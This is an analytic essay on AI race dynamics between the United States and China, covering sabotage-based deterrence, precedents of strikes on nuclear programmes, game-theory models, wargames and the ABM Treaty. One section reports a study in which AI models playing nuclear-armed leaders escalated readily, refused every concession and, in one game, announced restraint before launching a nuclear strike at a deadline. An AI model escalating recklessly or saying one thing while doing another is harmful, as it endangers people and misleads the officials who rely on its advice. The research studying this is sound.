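A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which the leader advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that drawing the line at fully automated research would leave it very late, because little time may remain between crossing that line and having a weapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so developers seem to be approaching this line gradually, with no obvious moment when they cross it.

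Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals, for example, have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the power grid. The example supports the point about ambiguity but is awkward for MAIM, because the same threat presumably covers American data centres and so should deter China from sabotaging them. Wildeford and Delaney emphasise this problem. If China has to risk a nuclear war to stop an American project, the United States may reasonably conclude that China is bluffing.

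A state could get round the problem by attacking anonymously. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it. But they also want each act of sabotage to convey the attacker's rising displeasure and show what it won't tolerate. An untraceable attack can't easily do that, because the victim doesn't know who objects or what would make the attacks stop. If there are only two serious competitors, the victim can guess, though it might guess wrong if a third country such as Russia wanted to slow them both.

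Intelligence is a further difficulty, because a government needs to know that its rival is close to the threshold. MIRI notices a circularity in MAIM. Its proponents expect the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without those rights. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence. That is true, but a public doctrine of sabotage still makes a false alarm more dangerous, because officials already know how they are supposed to respond.

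Analysts disagree about how much damage sabotage would do. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that developers can restore a saved copy if someone corrupts a training run, and that the Stuxnet malware probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more exposed than this suggests. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

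The proponents are probably right that a determined state could cause long delays, but the critics are right that delay may not deter. Suppose a project costs 1 and success would be worth 10. If sabotage is the only penalty, the project is still worth attempting unless sabotage would work more than 90 per cent of the time. If success is worth 100, sabotage would have to work more than 99 per cent of the time. The stronger the belief in decisive advantage, the more reliable the sabotage has to be, and MAIM is meant for a world in which that belief is strong. A cautious government might give up sooner to avoid losing its investment or starting a war. But stopping voluntarily also means losing the programme, so a government may see little reason to stop before someone forces it to.

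Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state has to spend time and money on protection, and it reveals its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. Delay also matters more when the race is close. If China is three months behind, a six-month American delay would put China ahead. But the United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China's project.

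In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay the Americans by six months. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. These are personal estimates, and the result depends heavily on what Chinese leaders come to believe. If the first figure were 30 per cent, the total would be about 11 per cent.

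Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese sabotage in that situation. This is compatible with the low probability of war in the RAND study, because his estimate includes cyberattacks and the hiring of criminals to cut cables, which governments do to each other without going to war. He thinks missile strikes are much less likely, and nuclear strikes less likely still.

### Harden the data centres or leave them exposed?

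A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its project and hurry. Mazarr points out that whoever reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to prevent it. The Lowy Institute also warns that a government might launch an unfinished and unsafe system because it fears its rival will launch first.

RAND's researchers and MAIM's proponents draw opposite conclusions from this. The RAND study, as Clark quotes it, recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would be harder and achieve less. Mazarr recommends much the same. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

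Once the protection is in place, RAND's argument seems stronger, because a government that expects an attack to fail has little reason to launch it. The risk comes during the years of construction, when a rival that sees concrete going up around the data centres may decide that it must attack before the work is finished. Its chance of success is declining, as in any preventive war. Hardening might also persuade an attacker to use bigger weapons, as it did in Iran.

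### What happened when the target was a nuclear programme

The United States faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when it expected China to build an atomic bomb. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev on joint action against the programme, or at least Soviet acceptance of American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year found that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance less than people feared, and that bombing the known sites would delay the programme by a few years at best. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack.

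China tested one a month later. As late as August, American analysts had thought it would not have enough nuclear fuel to do so that year. They expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. So the officials who had doubted the intelligence were right. Fear of attack affected China's effort mainly by making it more expensive. From the mid-1960s China built duplicate plants in its mountainous interior, including one inside a mountain. It had a hydrogen bomb by 1967. The United States lived with the shift in power that Kennedy had considered intolerable, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

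Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 and destroyed it before Iraq had loaded any fuel. The raid succeeded militarily, but its effect on Iraq's ambitions was probably the opposite of what Israel wanted. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without a firm programme to build one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein secretly started a much larger effort based on enriching uranium. Foreign governments badly underestimated this effort until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

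Defenders of the raid can still argue that it closed off the plutonium route and that the secret programme had not produced a bomb ten years later. But it took a war and intrusive inspections to end that programme. Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor is a better example of success, because Syria, which had relied on North Korean help, did not rebuild it.

Iran had learned from Osirak, so it spread its programme over several sites and put an enrichment plant at Fordow deep inside a mountain. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Nine days later American aircraft dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors,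 who lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Within a year the United States and Iran were at war again.

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American action against Iran. The comparison supports their claim that states will use force against a programme they fear, but it gives less reason to expect stability. Years of sabotage, assassinations and open warnings did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the bombing left the attackers knowing less about the programme than before.

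A state could recover more easily from an attack on its AI programme than from one on its nuclear programme. A destroyed reactor takes years to replace, but a developer can keep copies of a trained model in several countries, and its researchers know how to train another. However, a state that lost most of its best chips might wait a long time for new ones.

The attackers in these cases already had nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, and the targets did not. That fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states with a weapon are more likely to attack to remain the only one, or one of a few, than states that lag behind are to attack a leader. The precedents are a poor guide to what the United States and China would do, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest parallel is probably from 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China's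 nuclear sites after China had already built a few bombs. Soviet officials asked how the United States would react, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

### Why a laggard might prefer to follow

A state that can stay close behind its rival has no need to attack. If China can reproduce each American advance within months, the United States may never gain a lead large enough for China to go to war over. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up by exploiting gaps in the export controls and by training on the output of American models. This explanation serves Anthropic's interests, but if it is right, each gap the United States closes also gives China less reason to hold back from an attack.

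Stealing a finished model would be better still. It costs far less than a war, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably do it if it tried. Likewise, CNAS wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets there first. But a thief with a tenth as many chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing research.

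A state that is behind may also doubt that being second is so bad. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of moving first are smaller than people expect, because armies adapt to their enemies and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to defeat them easily. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would warrant an attack.

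These reasons weaken if progress accelerates, because a three-month delay then means a much larger gap in capability, and stolen models would go out of date before the thief could use them.

### Taiwan

China could also slow American AI without attacking American territory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for training AI. A blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply, and an invasion would probably wreck the factories, which depend on foreign machines, materials and specialists.

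Losing Taiwan's factories would set back AI in the United States more than in China, because export controls already keep China from getting most of the AI chips made there, and the better the controls work, the less China has to lose. This is one of the stronger arguments for selling China some chips, such as the H200, although they would also help it catch up.

The damage to American AI would be gradual, because chips already in data centres would keep working. If American computing capacity would otherwise have doubled in a year, a year without new chips would leave it at half the level it would have reached. That is a serious delay, but it would do little to stop a project that was only months from success. China would also risk war with the United States and the loss of much of its trade. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI, so fear of American AI is more likely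 to affect when China acts than whether it wants the island.

A war over Taiwan that began for other reasons might be the most likely route to an attack on AI programmes. Delaney notes that strikes on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports this. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, in the first days of their war and about eight months before Israel bombed it. Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

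## What do exercises, game models and simulations show about how an AI race would be played?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival close to AGI. Researchers have tried to work out what a government would do by having people act out the decision, writing the incentives as equations, and setting AI models against each other in simulated nuclear crises.

### A simulated cabinet meeting

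In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. Someone playing the national security adviser leads each two-hour session. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI.

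The players had to judge two technical claims, one about what China could do in a year and one from a company with a reason to exaggerate. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about what would go wrong if China crossed the threshold first, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to cross it would keep its advantage.

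Some of the players' options would have helped American AI but could have made relations with China less stable, including in a crisis. How seriously players considered these options depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so fast that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

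All the players had the same briefing, so their different recommendations came from differences between the players. That supports the idea that beliefs can push officials towards risky moves even when the evidence is the same. But a player who already favoured confronting China could easily have justified that position by adopting the view that AGI confers a lasting lead. RAND could test whether the belief affects recommendations by telling half the groups that the lead would last and the other half that it would fade.

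The players were also all on the American side, and the scenario's designers wrote China's moves in advance. The exercise can therefore show how Americans might respond to a Chinese crash programme, but not how China would respond in turn.

Six runs is a small sample, but normal for this field. A review in War on the Rocks found that most wargames presented as analytic had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough control games. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal of these games as preparedness rather than prediction. When he wrote, his team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with about 13 people per session and more than 1,400 player-hours in total. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations, which could allow much better comparisons if enough of them use the same scenario.

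Some apparent findings of a game come from the people who run it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of another game, Intelligence Rising, with 12 players in Paris. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's decision is some evidence of how people behave in a race, but the higher risk of invasion is evidence only of what the moderator believed.

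### To accelerate or hold back

Equations let anyone see what the modeller assumed. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The winner's payoff is *A* and the loser's is *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

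Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 per cent. The table gives a country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is large.

| Shared cost | The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hold back | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 30 | Hold back | 60 | 14 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50, although both could have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When the cost is 30, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does too, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. The game changes from one kind to the other when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 here.

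But mutual acceleration is stable at any cost, even one of a million. In the model, the full cost applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a country whose rival is already racing can't make the world any safer by holding back and would only be more likely to lose. The result depends largely on this assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one.

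They also assume that the two countries agree about the risks and rewards. We can use the same equations to see what happens when the countries disagree. Suppose the United States expects payoffs of 100 and 20, China expects only 60 and 30, and both put the shared cost at 10. China would hold back if the United States did, but the United States accelerates regardless, and China's best reply is then to accelerate too. So one country's belief in a decisive advantage is enough to start a race, whereas the fear of surprise attack is worst when both sides believe in striking first. This matters because belief in a decisive advantage currently seems to be mainly American.

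In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. The following results assume that each country sticks to one pace throughout and that the prizes and odds are the same as before. If the shared cost is above 16, restraint can last even if holding back earns somewhat less per round than accelerating. If the cost is below 16, restraint can last only if holding back earns more. With a shared cost of 10, holding back must earn at least 0.67 more per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and at least 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. When the shared cost is below 16, restraint is therefore harder to keep up if AGI seems close.

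It is also hard to see why a slower country would earn more. Each country can partly avoid this problem by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AGI is far enough away, it is then enough that both earn more when both hold back than when both race. But a country can carry out this threat only if it can tell when the other has accelerated, and a training run is easy to hide.

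### From sabotage to war

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Both sides carry out the sabotage in this game, whereas supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) hope that the threat alone would be enough. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and finally pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition intensifies the rivalry.

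Repetition makes things worse here, although it often helps rivals to cooperate. Some invented numbers show how it can stop helping. Suppose each country earns 3 a year if both cooperate and 1 a year if both sabotage, and a country that betrays a trusting rival earns 4 for one year. Over a long period the betrayal is a mistake, because the country gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every year afterwards. Now suppose the betrayal also brings a 10 per cent chance of ending the contest with a victory worth 200. The initial gain rises to 21 on average, which is more than the 20 lost over ten years of punishment.

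The threat of later punishment works only if the rival will still be able to punish. A secure second strike would largely remove the temptation, because no breakthrough could then end the contest without heavy losses. Root's last model adds risks that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI and its spread to others. These risks can lead the two to cooperate to stop AI from spreading.

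### The "suicide region"

We might expect a large enough shared danger to make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. In this model the race is already under way, and each country must decide whether to deploy its AGI now or let the other go first. The AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it, but it is safe only with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both countries lose *D*. Deploying costs *I*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

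- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever *πV* is more than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, deploying it means a loss of 10, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each side. The leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200, so both rush to deploy, even though each would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead, the expected losses are 1,930 and 2,000, and leading is still better by 70. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits can normally expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to start one.

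The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, in which case neither loses anything. Let *r* be the chance that the rival will deploy if this country waits. Waiting then has an expected loss of 200*r*, which is better than losing 130 as long as *r* is below 65 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, waiting is better as long as *r* is below 96.5 per cent. So a bigger catastrophe does deter deployment, unless each country is almost certain that the other will deploy. Tan's bleak conclusion depends on treating the rival's acceleration as the default, which may become true late in a race.

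Tan's point about overconfidence is more worrying. Suppose each country thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Letting the rival go first then has an expected loss of 300, which is 170 worse than going first. This difference grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the country most afraid of disaster can be the keenest to deploy. Both countries can believe this, though at most one can be right. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have justified their own projects in much this way.

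One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the original numbers, a follower guaranteed 44 per cent of the prize would be content to wait. But the follower would need some way to hold the winner to that promise, which is the commitment problem again.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion from similar assumptions. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the winner takes everything. Each state loses *C* if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

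The next table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. It expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe costs more than | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is half as large | 0.3 | 3.9 |
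| Winner takes everything, but the outcome is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be at most as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. A smaller prize for the winner makes restraint much easier. So does a less predictable outcome, because racing is then less likely to secure victory. Roussel and colleagues describe this unpredictability as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always builds it, so the number measures how much luck decides the winner.

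If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to risk racing, but the laggard can win only by cutting corners.

In this model, unlike the two pessimistic ones (RAND's and Tan's), a country's caution reduces the danger even if its rival goes ahead. Under the first row's conditions, a country that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, its superintelligence is safe. Pausing therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, which matters a great deal if the catastrophe is bad enough.

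But a state in this model can win while pausing, so pausing amounts to racing carefully. Even when both states pause, one of them ends up with superintelligence, which makes the model less useful for understanding a ban under which nobody would build it.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models such a ban more directly, by giving both sides a payoff of 0 if neither builds. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom, an agreement not to build is stable when the chance of doom is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if *D* equals *W*, and 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because nobody loses in a working agreement. But the harm from losing matters as soon as either side doubts that the other will comply, and the post acknowledges that verification is the hard part.

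Whether these results apply to real governments depends on how bad their leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The polls and letters show that many people are worried, but Trump has since revoked the order. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That is a reason to check their reading of the political trend, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

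None of these models can predict a race, because the modellers chose the payoffs. They are more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a confident argument. Someone who says that rivals will inevitably race is assuming either that the prize is large compared with the shared danger or that the other side will go ahead whatever happens, and evidence could support or weaken either assumption.

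### AI models in a nuclear crisis

Simulating a crisis is much cheaper with AI models than with officials. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The 21 games ran to 329 turns, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

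On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously and could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew it was an accident.

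| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases, and two of them were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The figures for tactical weapons are more striking, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their mildest choice was to return to their starting position, which they did in about 7 per cent of choices.

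Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time it faced another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it won six of its eight games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but lost four of its six games with one.

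In one of these games, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn before the deadline, describing it as "strictly limited to military targets". Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did.

The deadline may not have caused all of this. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also involved the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from the effects of these other features. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them. The set-up also encouraged aggression in other ways. The instructions made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks, every game had a winner, and the models faced no real consequences for destroying a simulated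 city.

The results also come from three models that companies will soon replace, if they haven't already. The models differed so much from each other that the figures can't be treated as typical of AI in general. However, Payne cites an earlier study that found similar behaviour. In it, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

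That sensitivity may be the main danger if leaders take advice from such systems. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for analysis and scenario planning. A model's advice could matter even if no government gives it control of weapons. An official might ask a model for options and mention that the rival will have AGI within 12 months. That deadline, like the one in Two Moonshots, could make the advice more aggressive even if the estimate behind it is poor. Sensible staff would ask the question several times, with and without the deadline, and use more than one model.

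The advice could also make a crisis worse even if no one follows it. If a government learns that its rival consults a system that tends to escalate as time runs out, it has reason to think an attack is more likely. That brings it closer to striking first.

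## When has fear of instability produced restraint?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all their territory undefended against each other's missiles. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) might have saved lives in a war, but many American officials and scientists had come to believe that these defenses would speed up the arms race and make war more likely. In the same talks, the two governments set no limit on MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that gave a much more direct advantage to whichever side struck first. Many of the same people feared both technologies, so fear alone can't explain why the superpowers restrained only one.

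### How a shield can look like part of an attack

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and one of them builds 200 interceptors that never miss. If the other fires all its missiles, 800 warheads still arrive. But if a first strike has already destroyed 800 of those missiles, the interceptors stop the remaining 200. Golden Dome poses the same problem for Chinese planners.

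The country without a shield can restore its ability to retaliate by building 200 more missiles, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. If both build shields, each can hope to escape retaliation only by striking first.

The danger was never this stark, because real interceptors miss and both superpowers also had missile submarines, which an attack on silos wouldn't hit.

### Kosygin's objection

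The Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow in the mid-1960s. President Johnson wanted to negotiate before building an American system in response, although he thought doing nothing might cause "a helluva political crisis", as Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

Soviet leaders found the American case against defences perverse. In February 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, told British ministers in London that the Americans preferred missiles to interceptors because they were cheaper, which amounted to "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But according to the notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he also said he understood that one side's defences encourage the other to build more offensive weapons. He did not want to build such costly systems, but he worried that if both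 sides gave up ABMs, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. The competition did move in that direction in the 1970s.

Johnson tried again in June 1967, when he met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that on the morning of the 23rd Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than ABMs did. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans would consider the whole arms race, including both kinds of weapons. Kosygin apparently thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences, and Johnson had to correct him more than once. The lunch ended before McNamara had finished. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later said privately that McNamara would have done better with a smaller audience.

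A better presentation might not have helped much. Kieninger points out that the Politburo had not authorised Kosygin to bargain, and that Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles before they negotiated. Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, and Kosygin replied that they should deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

That December a group of American scientists took the argument to Moscow. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the record published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, shows the chemist Paul Doty arguing that both sides should have a secure second-strike capability. Jack Ruina, an engineer, told the Soviet academicians that multiple warheads were meant to get through defences but that a rival might see them as a first-strike force. When one academician asked whether ABMs had led to MIRVs, George Rathjens said they had, and that the Americans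 were perhaps overreacting. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was also in the American party, and he became President Nixon's national security adviser 13 months later.

### Safeguard and the Senate

After Glassboro, Johnson approved Sentinel, a limited missile defense meant mainly to stop a future Chinese missile force. Its 17 planned bases would have held interceptors with nuclear warheads, which alarmed people living nearby. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which had 12 planned sites and would protect American missile silos first.

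Defending silos is much less threatening than defending cities, because it protects a country's ability to retaliate while leaving its cities exposed to retaliation. But Nixon hoped that Safeguard might eventually cover cities too, and its radars would have been spread across the country, so Soviet planners could not be sure that the United States would stop at silos.

Many members of Congress opposed Safeguard because they doubted that it would work, feared another round of the arms race and distrusted the defence industry. In August 1969 the Senate tied on an amendment to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote against the amendment.

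Kissinger understood that a ban on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences would make the Soviet second strike more secure, a point arms controllers feared he had missed, and he privately counted this against a ban. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation after an American first strike more destructive. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) explains that Kissinger thought a president facing such retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis.

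### An offer the Soviets accepted

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was describing ABMs as destabilising, and the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow. The CIA thought this was probably because Soviet officials had realised that a determined attacker could swamp the system or exhaust its interceptors. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, counted 64 launchers around Moscow, nearly all of them complete, and no work on any others. The full American Safeguard system would have had 879.

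In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviets quickly agreed. The offer suited them because they could keep the defences they already had around Moscow. The Americans were building their sites beside missile fields, and Congress had little interest in paying for one around Washington.

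The White House spent the next year trying to back out of its own proposal. It asked for four sites at missile fields in exchange for the one at Moscow, then for three, then for two. The Soviets thought four to one was absurd. Kissinger's staff estimated that a four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles than no defence, in the worst case they foresaw for 1979. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted to a colleague that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites" and couldn't understand how he had come to accept the capital-only offer.

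Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. The treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and the other at a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It forbade a nationwide defence and restricted radars, and each side would check the other's compliance by satellite. A protocol in 1974 cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one in North Dakota, which opened in 1975 and which Congress soon shut down.

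In the earlier example, 100 interceptors would stop only half of the 200 surviving warheads, so the country that struck first would still lose its cities. Even so, American military planners took the Moscow site seriously. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that massive attacks on Soviet ABM sites remained among the first actions in American war plans after the treaty.

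The negotiators also banned some weapons that nobody had built. In July 1971 Pentagon officials thought it unwise to rule out future technologies such as lasers, while Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to cover every conceivable way of stopping a missile. Kissinger preferred to put the question off, since such weapons would not matter before the 1980s. Nixon mostly sided with Smith. The treaty forbade either country to develop, test or deploy ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, but the Americans insisted that it allow research on fixed land-based lasers.

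### Why did they sign?

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) makes the stability argument that limits on ABMs would do much to slow the competition in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. But preambles are public justifications, and three other explanations also fit much of the record.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
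|---|---|---|
| Fear of instability | American scientists, diplomats and arms controllers argued for limits on these grounds | Why Nixon and Kissinger kept asking for more sites |
| Cost | Congress was reluctant to pay, and Kosygin called ABMs very costly | Why the two sides needed a treaty to save money |
| Technology that did not work | Safeguard would have saved few missiles, and attackers could swamp Moscow's defences | Why each side worried about the other's system |
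| Soviet wish to stop an American lead | The Soviets pressed for an agreement on ABMs alone | Why the United States agreed |

A treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) was useful because each government doubted its own system but still had to plan its retaliatory force around the chance that its rival's interceptors would improve. If ABMs had only been expensive and ineffective, each government could have stopped building them without a treaty.

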